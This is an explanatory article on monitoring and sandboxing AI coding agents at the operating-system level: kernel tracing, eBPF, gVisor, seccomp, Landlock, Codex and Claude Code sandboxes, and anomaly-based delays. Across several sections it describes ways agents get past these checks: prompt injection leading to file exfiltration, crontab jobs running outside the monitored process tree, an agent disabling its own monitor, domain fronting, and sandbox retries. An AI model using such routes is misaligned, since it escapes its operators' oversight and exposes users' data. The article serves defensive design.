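# Monitoring and rate limiting AI agents' tool use at the operating-system level

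## How an agent's tool call reaches the kernel, and where it can be watched or stopped

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output by running shell commands, editing files and calling services. Monitoring an agent at the operating-system level means watching those actions from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which alone controls files, processes, memory and the network. To get access to any of these, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file, start a program or connect to a server. The kernel can record the request, refuse it or make the program wait. Rate limiting refuses or delays requests to limit how many actions an agent takes in a given time.

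Security tools applied these mechanisms to ordinary programs long before anyone built agents. Agents are harder to predict because the same request can lead to different commands on each run, so an operator cannot write down beforehand what a normal run looks like. This raises the questions of how much an operator can learn about misuse from kernel records, and whether limits that change with the agent's behaviour work better than fixed rules. Most of the published work is on Linux.

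### From "run the tests" to a system call

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent as a model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts and tool calls. The framework and the loop make up the harness, the software around the model.

Suppose a developer types "run the tests". The model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is a shell and the argument is the command `make test`. No test has started on the developer's machine yet. The harness reads the request, creates a child process and runs a shell in it. The shell runs `make`, `make` starts Python, Python runs the tests, and the harness puts whatever they print into the model's next prompt.

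Other tools reach the kernel differently. A file-editing tool may run inside the harness, in which case the kernel records only that the harness opened and wrote a file. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. If it runs on somebody else's machine, the local kernel can record little beyond a network connection.

The Linux tool strace prints the system calls a program makes. For the test run it would print something like this (an invented example, cut down to a few lines):

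```
[pid 4101] execve("/bin/sh", ["sh", "-c", "make test"], ...) = 0
[pid 4101] execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "test"], ...) = 0
[pid 4101] clone(...) = 4102
[pid 4102] execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "-m", "pytest"], ...) = 0
[pid 4102] openat(AT_FDCWD, "tests/test_login.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
[pid 4102] openat(AT_FDCWD, "local.cfg", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
[pid 4102] connect(4, {sa_family=AF_INET, sin_port=htons(5432), sin_addr=inet_addr("127.0.0.1")}, 16) = 0
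```

Each line gives the call's name, its arguments in parentheses and its return value, as the manual page *strace(1)* explains. `execve` replaces the program running in a process, so process 4101 is first a shell and then `make`. `clone` creates the child process 4102. `openat` opens a file and returns a number for it, or -1 and an error if the file does not exist. `connect` opens a connection, here to a database on the same machine. One tool call that starts a real test run can produce thousands of these lines.

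A monitor can use the process numbers on the left to separate the agent's activity from everything else on the machine. A process tree is a process together with every process it has started, directly or indirectly. Zheng and colleagues build the tree from process-creation events inside the kernel and pass on only what the agent or its descendants do. This catches activity that the harness's own log can miss. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a temporary script that runs and disappears within milliseconds, and a helper process that starts a detached child and exits at once.

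An attacker can still get a command to run outside the agent's process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds an entry to the crontab, the list of commands that a Linux machine runs on a schedule. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the command. Because the agent didn't start the scheduler, the new process is outside the agent's tree, and the agent may have exited by then.

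### Where a sensor or a guard can sit

strace relies on ptrace, the kernel's debugging interface, which stops a process on entry to a system call and again on return. It therefore catches the operation both before and after it happens. It can interfere as well: the manual lists options that make a chosen call fail with a chosen error, or that hold the process for a set time at entry or exit. On paper this is already a guard that can refuse and slow an agent. The trouble is the cost. Findlay, in *Security Applications of Extended BPF Under the Linux Kernel*, gives typical slowdowns of 10 to 100 times and a worst case of 442 times, and blames the constant pausing and the switching between program and kernel. These are older figures, and strace has a mode that stops the process only at the calls the user wants to trace. That mode has a catch of its own. If another filter refuses the call first,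 strace may never learn of it, and the refused attempt is missing from the trace.

Most recent work instead uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel. Before a program runs, the verifier rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. According to Findlay, a program can't contain unbounded loops, must check the bounds of its memory accesses, and is limited to 512 bytes of stack and a million instructions. An eBPF program can keep data between events, so it can count the files an agent opens or remember that the agent read a certain file. It is too limited to run a language model that judges whether an action fits a request, so such judgements have to be made outside the kernel, usually after the action.

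Whether an eBPF program can stop anything depends on where it sits. Tracepoints are fixed markers in the kernel's source code, and kprobes are probes that an operator attaches to kernel functions at run time. A probe at the entry of a function has the arguments but not the outcome; a return probe, as Kariuki, Martin and Fetzer (2026), in *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments*, put it, fires at function exit. Programs at these points normally only watch. (Some can send the process a kill signal, which may arrive too late for the operation that set it off.)

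A Linux Security Module (LSM) hook runs before an operation happens, at a point where the kernel checks whether to allow it. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* shows an eBPF program attached to the hook for changes to memory permissions. If the memory belongs to the heap, the area a program uses for its working data, the eBPF program returns the error "operation not permitted" and the kernel refuses the change. The eBPF program could instead write a record for later audit and let the change through. Seccomp and Landlock, which many sandboxes use, also allow or block operations before they happen.

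| Observation point | When it acts | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| strace (through ptrace) | Before and after the call | Yes, by injecting an error, but at a high cost in speed |
| Tracepoint or kprobe at entry | Before | Normally no |
| Tracepoint or probe at return | After, with the result | No |
| eBPF program on an LSM hook | Before | Yes |

Whether a monitor hooks an operation before or after it runs also affects what it records. Cui and colleagues use return-side hooks to keep failed or denied operations out of their graph of causes. They count a read or write only if the kernel reports that some bytes moved, and a rename only if it succeeded. This is sensible for reconstructing what happened, but a monitor that keeps only successes misses attempts worth knowing about, such as an agent trying five credential files and being denied access to all of them.

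Some kernel interfaces, such as io_uring, perform operations without a separate system call for each one. InfoQ (2025) reported that tools that trace system calls can miss these operations, so hooks on kernel objects such as files and sockets complement the tracing.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Everything so far assumes that the agent and the sensor share a kernel, as they do when the agent runs in an ordinary Docker container. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux uses namespaces to give the group its own list of files, process numbers or network devices, and control groups to count and limit its resources. The container's system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a sensor on the host can record every one of them. The same process may have different numbers inside and outside the container, but strace has an option that prints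 both.

Sharing the host's kernel is a security risk, because a flaw in that kernel exposes the host. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives by which kernel the agent's programs call. It counts 37 published vulnerabilities for standard Docker containers over ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10, and one for containers with a user-space kernel. These counts also depend on how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

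gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, is such a user-space kernel. It answers the agent's system calls itself while running as an ordinary program on the host. An introduction for security researchers by gVisor uses the call `getpid`, with which a process asks for its own number. gVisor looks the number up in its own table and replies, and the host's kernel receives no system call at all. Other requests do lead to calls on the host, but of a different kind: when one sandboxed process waits for data from another, the host may only get a generic call for putting threads to sleep and waking them. A host-side trace of gVisor is therefore a trace of gVisor's own housekeeping, and nobody could read `make test` out of it.

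gVisor's *Resource Model* compares the sandbox to a virtual machine, an opaque process whose inner processes do not appear on the host. What the host keeps is coarser: packets on their way through the network, total memory, and the totals of the control group. These are enough for some purposes. The host can still tighten the sandbox's control group while the agent runs, so an operator can slow an agent whose individual actions are invisible from outside.

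To observe actions inside a gVisor sandbox, the sensor has to be in the sandbox's kernel. Falco, a tool that raises alerts on suspicious system events, could not monitor gVisor sandboxes before version 0.32.1 because gVisor intercepted the events before they reached the host's kernel, according to InfoQ's *Open-Source Threat Detection Tool Falco Adds Support for Google gVisor* (2022). According to gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring*, gVisor has trace points for all system calls and streams them to a separate process outside the sandbox. In a sample alert from Falco's documentation, `cat` opens `/etc/shadow`, the file with the password hashes, inside a gVisor container. The alert includes the file, the call (`openat`), the command and the container, but the fields for the parent process and its ancestors are empty, so an operator could not place `cat` in an agent's process tree from this alert alone.

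A full virtual machine also limits what the host can monitor, as stronger isolation generally does. The agent's system calls go to a guest kernel, and the host handles the machine as a whole, so monitoring individual calls requires a sensor in the guest, next to the agent. Hardware enclaves, which protect a program's memory even from the operating system, restrict monitoring further. Kariuki and colleagues report that Linux's standard probes for user programs never install in enclave code, and that attempts to read enclave memory from eBPF fail silently.

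### The trust assumption

All of this monitoring depends on the kernel and the sensor being intact. Cui and colleagues trust the Linux kernel, the eBPF verifier and runtime, and the privileged program that loads their monitor, but not the harness. They also assume that the attacker has no kernel-level privileges. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware beneath it have no vulnerabilities. They concede that no such software or hardware exists in practice, and try to come close by keeping the trusted part small.

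Only privileged users can attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks, and a user with those privileges can also detach them. An agent running as unrestricted root on the host could therefore switch off its own monitor, either because an attacker instructed it to or because it was trying to fix a slow machine. So the agent needs to run with fewer privileges than its monitor, and the monitor's records need to go somewhere the agent cannot write.

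### One record, several causes

An intact sensor in the right place gives an operator an accurate list of operations, but not their purpose. The difference between what the kernel records and what someone needs to know to judge misuse is called the semantic gap. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system-level monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Bao and colleagues note that whether a crontab entry is harmless depends on what somebody asked the agent to do.

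Harm can come from at least four places, and a monitor that closes the gap for one of them may do nothing for another.

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, a project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which led the agent to read `/etc/passwd` and send it to an outside server. A monitor that has both the user's request and a record of the agent's actions can detect that they don't match.

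A tampered tool is harder to catch that way. The user's request and the model's tool call are both legitimate, but the program that carries out the call does something extra, such as copying a key. Lu and colleagues cite studies that found that the tools people connect to agents lack sufficient security auditing. The model's text may contain no sign of the problem, which leaves the tool's system calls as the evidence.

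Sometimes the user is the one asking for harm. In Bao and colleagues' crontab case, the attacker tells the agent to install an hourly job that opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote party a command line on the machine. The action matches the request, so a consistency check passes it. Only a rule that forbids the action on this machine, no matter who asks for it, would stop it.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues watched a research agent call a web search tool with wrong arguments, receive an error, and keep repeating the same call. That loop mostly wasted resources. Deleting the wrong directory does more harm and takes only one command, so counting repeated calls would catch the loop but miss the deletion.

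### Four kinds of control

The responses to these problems fall into four kinds, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

A static policy is a set of rules, fixed before the run, that treat the same operation the same way every time. Lu and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies the agent all access to files under `/secure`. The rule applies regardless of what the agent did earlier or how often it requests access.

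A history-dependent policy also has fixed wording, but its answer depends on what the agent has already done. Lu and colleagues motivate it with a leak. If a static policy lets an agent read a sensitive file and also lets it write to an outbound connection, one has to assume that the file can get out. The static remedies are to forbid the reading altogether or to forbid the connection altogether, and either may cripple an honest task. Their alternative, in simplified notation, is

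Read(*f*, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬Write(*s*)

where *f* is the sensitive file, *s* the outbound connection, and □ means "at all times from then on". Once the agent has read *f* at time *t*, it may no longer write to *s*. An agent that never opens the file keeps its network access.

A fixed rate limit sets a constant cap on how many actions the agent may take in a given time, for instance 60 new processes a minute. A dynamic rate limit is a cap or delay that tightens or loosens with the agent's observed behaviour. For example, the cap might start at 60 new processes a minute, fall to 10 when the agent opens files outside its project, and rise again once the agent has stopped doing so for a while.

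A constant cap is a fixed limit, even if it seems to the agent to react to its behaviour. If *n* is the number of processes started in the past minute, a fixed limit of 60 permits another one while *n* < 60. A dynamic limit permits another one while *n* < *L*, where *L* changes with the agent's behaviour. The fixed limit blocks the sixty-first process in a minute whether it belongs to a legitimate build or a runaway loop, and an attacker who needs only three processes never reaches it. Similarly, a control group with a constant memory ceiling is a fixed limit, and it becomes part of a dynamic one only if something lowers or raises the ceiling in response to what the agent's processes do.

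## Static sandboxes for coding agents: seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that run on a developer's machine with the developer's access to files. Both come with a sandbox that applies a static policy to the shell commands the agent runs. The harness passes the rules to the operating system before it starts a command, and the operating system applies them to the command and every process it starts. The rules an operator can write depend on the underlying mechanism, because different information about an operation is available to each mechanism.

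### Seccomp: the call number and its raw arguments

Seccomp lets a process give the kernel a small filter program that runs on every system call the process makes. The filter receives the call's number, the processor type and the raw values of the arguments, and returns a verdict. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter can allow the call, allow and log it, make it fail with an error code, kill the process, or hand the decision to another program. If several filters apply, the kernel applies the strictest verdict. Child processes inherit the filters, so an agent can't escape them by starting a new shell.

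The test run in the previous section contained the call `openat(AT_FDCWD, "tests/test_login.py", O_RDONLY)`. strace could print the file's name because it read the name from the program's memory. A seccomp filter receives only the memory address of the name and cannot read what is stored there. It also receives `O_RDONLY`, which is a plain number, so a filter could refuse every `openat` call that opens a file for writing, but it cannot distinguish a test file from a private key. Similarly, a filter cannot check which server a program is contacting with `connect`, because the server's address is also behind a pointer. But `socket`, which the program calls before `connect`, takes the type of network as a plain number, so a filter can stop a program from creating any internet sockets.

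This limit exists because, if the filter checked a file name in the program's memory, another thread could replace the name before the kernel opened the file. The documentation describes system call filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes and states that it "isn't a sandbox" itself.

### Landlock: rights that can only shrink

Landlock checks access later, at LSM hooks, after the kernel has worked out which file or port the call refers to. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a process restricts itself by first listing the kinds of access to control, such as reading files, writing files or connecting over TCP. The kernel then denies all of these except where a rule grants them. A file rule grants rights on a directory and everything below it, and a network rule grants rights on a port number. Salaün's example lets a program read and execute files under `/usr` and make DNS queries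 on port 53.

A process needs no administrator privileges to do this, and it cannot undo it. It can add further sets of rules, each of which forms a new layer, and an access then needs the consent of every layer. If layer 1 grants the set of accesses *A*₁, layer 2 grants *A*₂ and so on, the process is left with

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

which can get smaller with each new layer but never larger. Child processes start with the same layers.

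Landlock also has gaps. A rule that allows port 443 allows every HTTPS server, because the rule contains no host name. Within a layer, one rule anywhere along a path is enough to grant access, so a layer that makes a project writable cannot also make the project's `.git` directory read-only. Protection also depends on the kernel version. Salaün's sample code drops any protection that the running kernel does not support, so the same program has no TCP restrictions on a kernel with an early version of Landlock.

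### Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux

macOS has a built-in framework called Seatbelt. Codex uses it through `sandbox-exec`, a program that starts a command together with a profile of what the command may do. Seatbelt covers files and network connections, and also Apple Events, the messages with which one Mac application controls another. Anthropic blocks Apple Events by default, since a command that could send them could launch other applications outside the sandbox.

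On Linux both agents now rely mainly on bubblewrap, a tool that runs a command in separate namespaces. The command gets a version of the file tree in which some directories are read-only or missing, and a network namespace with no outside connection. Codex moved to bubblewrap fairly recently, in version 0.115, and combines it with seccomp, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described an earlier sandbox that used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. Codex still falls back to Landlock on machines where bubblewrap doesn't work.

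### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | Yes | No, the user turns it on |
| Writing | The workspace and temporary directories | The working directory and a temporary directory |
| Reading | Broad, unless a profile denies it | Almost the whole computer |
| Network | Off | No domain allowed until someone approves it |
| Read-only inside the project | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` | Claude Code's settings, Git hooks, shell startup files and others |

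The restriction in the last row blocks a way out of the sandbox. Claude Code loads settings and hooks (commands it runs automatically at certain points) from files in the project. Anthropic points out that a command able to edit those files could grant itself permissions, or add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox.

File reads are the weak spot, because Claude Code's default lets sandboxed commands read credential files. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to write their own. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so a sandbox rule against reading `~/.aws` does not stop the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separately published sandbox program.

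Claude Code lets a sandboxed command reach the network only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each host. If a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user. Codex also asks when a command needs to use the network or write outside the workspace.

Both companies present the sandbox as a cure for approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives no figure to support this. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but doesn't explain how Anthropic counted them. The figure comes from the vendor and measures convenience more than safety. People may read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the post has no data on that or on how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

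### Nono: rights for a single tool call

Nono, an open-source sandbox from Luke Hinds's company nolabs, works with different agents and uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The basic sandbox's limits stay in place for as long as the process runs. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, a newer feature is meant to avoid broad permissions that last a whole session. It gives each tool call its own file access, network destinations and credentials, which expire when the call finishes.

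Nono's project page shows how an operator can give each command its own rights. The agent may call `git`, but `git` can access only the repository, trusted configuration files and Git's object store. `git` may start `ssh`, but the agent may not start it directly. The agent may also call `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which can use a GitHub token only for selected methods and paths of GitHub's API.

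The tool receives a stand-in for the real token and puts it in its request. Nono calls this stand-in a phantom credential. A proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real token from a store such as the system keychain and inserts it, but only if the request is going to the approved service. If a prompt injection makes the agent print its credentials, the agent leaks only a useless string. It can still misuse the account through the proxy, within whatever the proxy permits. Claude Code has a similar option, called masking, in which the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to swap in the real value.

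Nono's policy is still static in the sense used here. Its decisions depend on which program makes the request and which program started it, so two identical calls get the same result whatever the agent did in between. Help Net Security quotes a satisfied engineer at Datadog and reports more than 3,100 stars on GitHub, which is evidence of interest in the tool but little evidence of how well it withstands an attacker.

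### One policy, operation by operation

Suppose a developer keeps a web shop in `~/code/shop` and wants an agent to work on it under three rules: the project is writable, the rest of the home directory is unreadable, and the only network destination is the npm registry, from which JavaScript projects download packages. In the format of OpenAI's *Permissions*, a beta feature of Codex, the policy could look like this:

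```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.shop.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.shop.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

`:workspace` is a ready-made profile that makes the project writable. `":root" = "deny"` blocks access to the whole disk, including the home directory, and `:minimal` restores access to the system files that common tools need. The project stays writable because a narrower rule overrides a broader one.

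None of the kernel mechanisms could enforce all of these rules alone. Seccomp cannot filter by path. Landlock could protect the home directory by never granting access to it, but it could restrict network access only by port. The npm registry rule needs a proxy that checks host names and a sandbox that blocks every other network route.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a test report into the project | Allowed |
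| Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a private key | Refused |
| Add a line to `~/.bashrc` | Refused |
| Write a script into the project's `.git/hooks` | Refused |
| Download a package from `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed |
| Send a file to `attacker.example` | Refused |
| Connect to a test database on the same machine | Refused |
| Delete all the source code in the project | Allowed |
| Publish the source code as a package on `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed |

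The policy protects well against theft of files outside the project. It would also have stopped the README attack that Zheng and colleagues staged. The agent might still have read `/etc/passwd`, since ordinary tools use that file, but the connection to the attacker's server would have failed.

The two harmful operations at the bottom of the table are harder. The npm registry accepts uploads and downloads at the same address. An attacker could plant a prompt that contains a token for the attacker's own npm account and tells the agent to publish the shop's code there. A developer releasing a package also uploads code to the registry, but legitimately. A static policy is a function *f*(*o*, *r*) of an operation *o* and a resource *r*, so *f* has to return the same answer for a release and a theft if both consist of "send data to `registry.npmjs.org`". OpenAI says that its own domain rules do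 not establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

More detailed rules help up to a point. A proxy that reads requests, as Nono's does for GitHub, can distinguish downloads from uploads and allow only downloads. But an agent allowed to comment on a GitHub issue can still include a password in a comment. Deletion is also hard to restrict, because refactoring a project involves deleting files and the policy doesn't define how many deletions are too many.

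A host name also does not reliably show where a connection goes. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could use domain fronting, in which a connection names an allowed host but reaches a different one behind the same provider.

### The case for fixed rules

A static policy works from the agent's first command because it doesn't have to learn what normal behaviour looks like. Nobody has to respond to alarms either. It blocks a forbidden operation before it happens, so the private key in the example isn't stolen, whereas a detector that raised an alarm a second later might be too late to prevent the theft.

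It is also predictable enough to test beforehand. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, and `nono why` explains why Nono's sandbox would block a given path. Most usefully, the policy does not depend on knowing what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic contrasts this with permission rules, which check the text of a command before it runs. The sandbox applies to the running process, even if the command does more than its name suggests. If a tampered tool runs inside the sandbox and looks for SSH keys, it is blocked in the same way as an agent that is under prompt injection or has made a mistake.

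These are strong advantages, and a monitor that watches for suspicious behaviour has to be judged by what it adds to them. An agent fixing a web shop almost never needs to read an unrelated private key, so it makes little sense to allow the read and then estimate from the agent's behaviour whether it meant harm.

### Rules that are too wide or too narrow

But the operator has to choose the rules before knowing what the task will need. Slides from a course at UT Austin warn students that package installations fail when the network is off. The policy above would block access to the database in the previous section's test run, and most database drivers can't connect through Claude Code's proxy, even to an allowed host. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox.

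Users can widen the rules, and this is where much of the protection can disappear. To use Docker, Anthropic suggests excluding specific commands such as `docker compose` from the sandbox. An excluded command runs with the user's full access. Since `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox, as Anthropic itself points out. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` likewise gives an attacker somewhere to send stolen data. OpenAI takes a middle course with its own staff's use of Codex: a managed list allows expected destinations and blocks unwanted ones, and anything unfamiliar needs approval. (Some sensible rules, such as "run the tests before you commit", cannot be written as static rules however much care the operator takes, because they depend on earlier actions.)

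Refusals can also confuse the agent. On Linux, a program that ignores Claude Code's proxy gets the same errors as it would from a broken connection, such as "Network is unreachable" or "Temporary failure in name resolution". An agent that reads this may well try to repair a working network or repeat the command. When `git merge` tries to replace a protected file, Git reports "unable to unlink old", followed by "Read-only file system", with no mention of a policy. The cause is clearer when the proxy itself refuses a connection, because Claude Code then adds the blocked host's name to the command's result.

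Once the model has that information, it may try to run the command again without the sandbox. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, and in automatic mode a separate classifier model approves or rejects the retry. If the user has already written a rule that approves the command, such as one for everything that begins with `curl`, the rule also approves the retry, and the command runs outside the sandbox with no prompt. Users can switch these retries off. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, and this default is also worth changing.

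## Slowing a suspicious process: the pH system and the virus throttle

A static policy can only allow an operation or refuse it, and a wrong refusal stops legitimate work. Around 2000, researchers at the University of New Mexico and at Hewlett-Packard tried slowing suspicious processes instead of stopping them. A short delay does little harm to a legitimate process, and longer delays can stall an attack or give somebody time to deal with it. Delays were already common elsewhere; for example, the Unix login program waits after wrong passwords, and computers on an Ethernet wait longer and longer when their transmissions keep colliding. To slow suspicious processes, the kernel needs some measure of how suspicious a process is.

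### Learning a program's habits

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) borrows its idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. It describes a form of anomaly detection that records what a program does in normal runs and treats departures from that record as suspicious, so it doesn't need a description of the attack in advance. The record contains the names and order of the system calls, but not their arguments or timing.

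Complete traces of a program differ from run to run, but the order of calls over short stretches is much more consistent. The method slides a short window along the trace and records which calls occur near each other. Suppose the window is three calls long, and a small program reads its settings, writes a line to a log and reads its settings again:

```
open, read, close, open, write, close, open, read, close
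```

For every call, the profile lists the calls that came one place and two places before it:

| Call | One place before | Two places before |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | `close` | `read`, `write` |
| `read` | `open` | `close` |
| `write` | `open` | `close` |
| `close` | `read`, `write` | `open` |

Now the program runs again and makes the calls `open, read, write, close`. It has made all of these calls before, but the order is new. The profile has no `write` directly after `read`, no `write` two places after `open`, and no `close` two places after `read`. That makes three mismatches. A trace of *L* calls has at most

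*k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2)

mismatches, where *k* is the window length minus one. Here *k* = 2 and *L* = 4, so the maximum is 5 and the mismatch rate is 60%. (The 1996 version pairs each call with the calls after it instead of those before it, which gives the same pairs.)

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a mail server with several documented attacks. They sent 112 artificial messages through it, varying length, format, forwarding and other features, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the profile contained only about 1,500 pairs, and in one run of 10,000 calls, almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs, such as `ls` and `ftp`, had mismatch rates of 5% to 32% against sendmail's profile.

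Attacks on sendmail itself stood out less, with rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep forwarding mail to each other, reached 1.8% with no attacker involved. That is higher than the rate for some successful attacks, so the percentage alone would not separate an attack from a fault. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because the normal messages were used to build the profile and so could not mismatch it. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, later collected normal behaviour from live use as well.

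Forrest and colleagues state the two assumptions the method depends on. The first is that a program's calls are locally consistent, which they expect because most programs' code is static and makes its calls at fixed places. The second is that exploiting a security hole produces some unusual short sequence of calls. They expect the method to miss an intruder who simply uses somebody else's account.

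### From anomalies to delays

Forrest and colleagues analysed their traces after recording them. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (2000), Somayaji and Forrest moved the analysis into the Linux kernel and added an automated response. Their system, pH (short for process homeostasis), checks every system call of every process just before the kernel carries it out. It uses a window of six calls and keeps a separate profile for each executable file.

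pH counts a call as anomalous if it has at least one mismatch. In the toy example, `write` and `close` are both anomalous, so the three mismatches make two anomalous calls. Because the anomalies in the attacks that the New Mexico group had studied came in clusters, pH looks only at a process's last 128 calls. The number of anomalous calls among them is the locality frame count, or LFC, and it sets the delay:

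delay = 2^LFC × delay factor

An operator chooses the delay factor, and a factor of 0 switches the delays off. When the LFC is zero, there is no delay. Somayaji and Forrest used a factor of 4 and measured time in jiffies, which were hundredths of a second on their machines. One recent anomaly therefore gives 2 × 4 = 8 jiffies, or 0.08 seconds. Other counts work out as follows:

| Anomalous calls among the last 128 | Delay for each call |
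|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 0.16 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 2 minutes 44 seconds |
| 16 | 44 minutes |
| 18 | 2 hours 55 minutes |

This is a dynamic rate limit. A process with four recent anomalies can make at most about three calls every two seconds, and the limit loosens as the anomalies drop out of the last 128 calls. Until then, the delay applies to every call, including familiar ones. A single anomaly therefore delays a process by about 10 seconds in total, spread over 128 calls. Each further anomaly doubles the delay, so an occasional false alarm does little harm, but a dozen anomalies close together effectively halt the process. Network connections and other programs waiting for the process may also time out.

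pH learns each profile while the machine is in use. It keeps two versions of the profile. The training version takes in every new pair, while the testing version stays fixed and is the standard for detecting anomalies. When the training version has gone long enough without changing, pH copies it over the testing version. If a process's LFC exceeds 12, pH discards the training version so that it does not learn an attack as normal behaviour. But if anomalies occur slowly over a long period and their total passes another limit, pH accepts the new behaviour. Somayaji and Forrest suggest setting that limit below 10 on a new system and to at least 20 once the system has settled down.

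pH also has a cruder response. When a process calls `execve` to run a different program, pH loads the new program's profile, by which an attacker's shell might look perfectly normal. pH therefore remembers the highest LFC the process has reached, and an operator can have it refuse every `execve` from a process that has exceeded a threshold.

### Three attacks

Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an attacker root privileges. Two went through sshd, the server for remote logins, and the third used sendmail to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel.

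| Attack | With delays only | With `execve` refused |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor password in sshd | The attacker logs in over a slow connection | pH stops the attack |
| Buffer overflow in sshd | The attacker gets a slow root shell | pH stops the attack |
| Kernel flaw, through sendmail | Delays of at least two hours stall the attack | No effect |

Delays alone stopped only one of the three attacks. The two sshd attacks were short and caused five and four anomalies, too few for the delays to grow long enough to stop them. In the overflow attack, each system call made by the root shell took an extra 0.64 seconds. Somayaji and Forrest suggest that this might make an attacker think the attack wasn't working, but that is a weak defence against someone who already has root.

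The sendmail attack produced many more anomalies, including 47 in one process. Refusing `execve` didn't help, because the attack doesn't need sendmail to run a privileged shell. It leaves one in a temporary directory instead. The delays did work, but the formula doesn't keep them to a practical length. If all 47 anomalies fell within 128 calls, each call would be delayed by about 178,000 years. Somayaji and Forrest propose killing any process whose delay reaches a set limit, such as 30 minutes.

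Three attacks are a small test, and the researchers built the sshd profile from logins they performed themselves. The results still show that delay and refusal cover different cases, so an operator would want both.

### Living with pH

pH's check added about 4.7 microseconds to each system call. That made simple calls several times slower, but most programs spend little of their time on system calls. Compiling the Linux kernel took 4% longer and listing every file on the disk took about 10% longer, while the game Quake 2 ran at the same speed. pH's delays were switched off during all these measurements.

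False alarms were the bigger problem. Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers. Privileged programs with narrow jobs, such as login, sendmail and cron (which runs scheduled commands), settled into a stable profile within a day or two and then caused few anomalies. Large programs such as the editor emacs and the browser Netscape tended never to settle, and pH never delayed them because it counts anomalies only against a finished profile.

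Small, repetitive programs caused a different problem. The desktop clock asclock makes many nearly identical calls, so pH soon treated its profile as complete. When the user moved a window or changed desktops, asclock behaved differently and pH slowed it down. The same happened to the X server, which controls the display, and delaying it could freeze the user's entire session. Starting and stopping the X server a few times during training avoided most of these problems.

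This weakens the argument that a gradual response makes false alarms harmless. A delayed clock is only a nuisance, but when the display server is delayed, the programs that depend on it stop working too. Somayaji and Forrest blame their training rule, which counts calls rather than elapsed time, so a busy program can finish training before it has done most of what it normally does. They describe false alarms on their own machines but don't say how many there were.

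### The virus throttle

The virus throttle from Hewlett-Packard does not need a profile of any program. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as fast as possible, while a normal machine makes new connections slowly and often returns to machines it contacted recently. The throttle therefore delays only connections to new machines.

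In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) built the throttle as a Linux kernel module. The throttle keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses, and connections to these go through at once. If the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same address, and puts that address on the list in place of the oldest one. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

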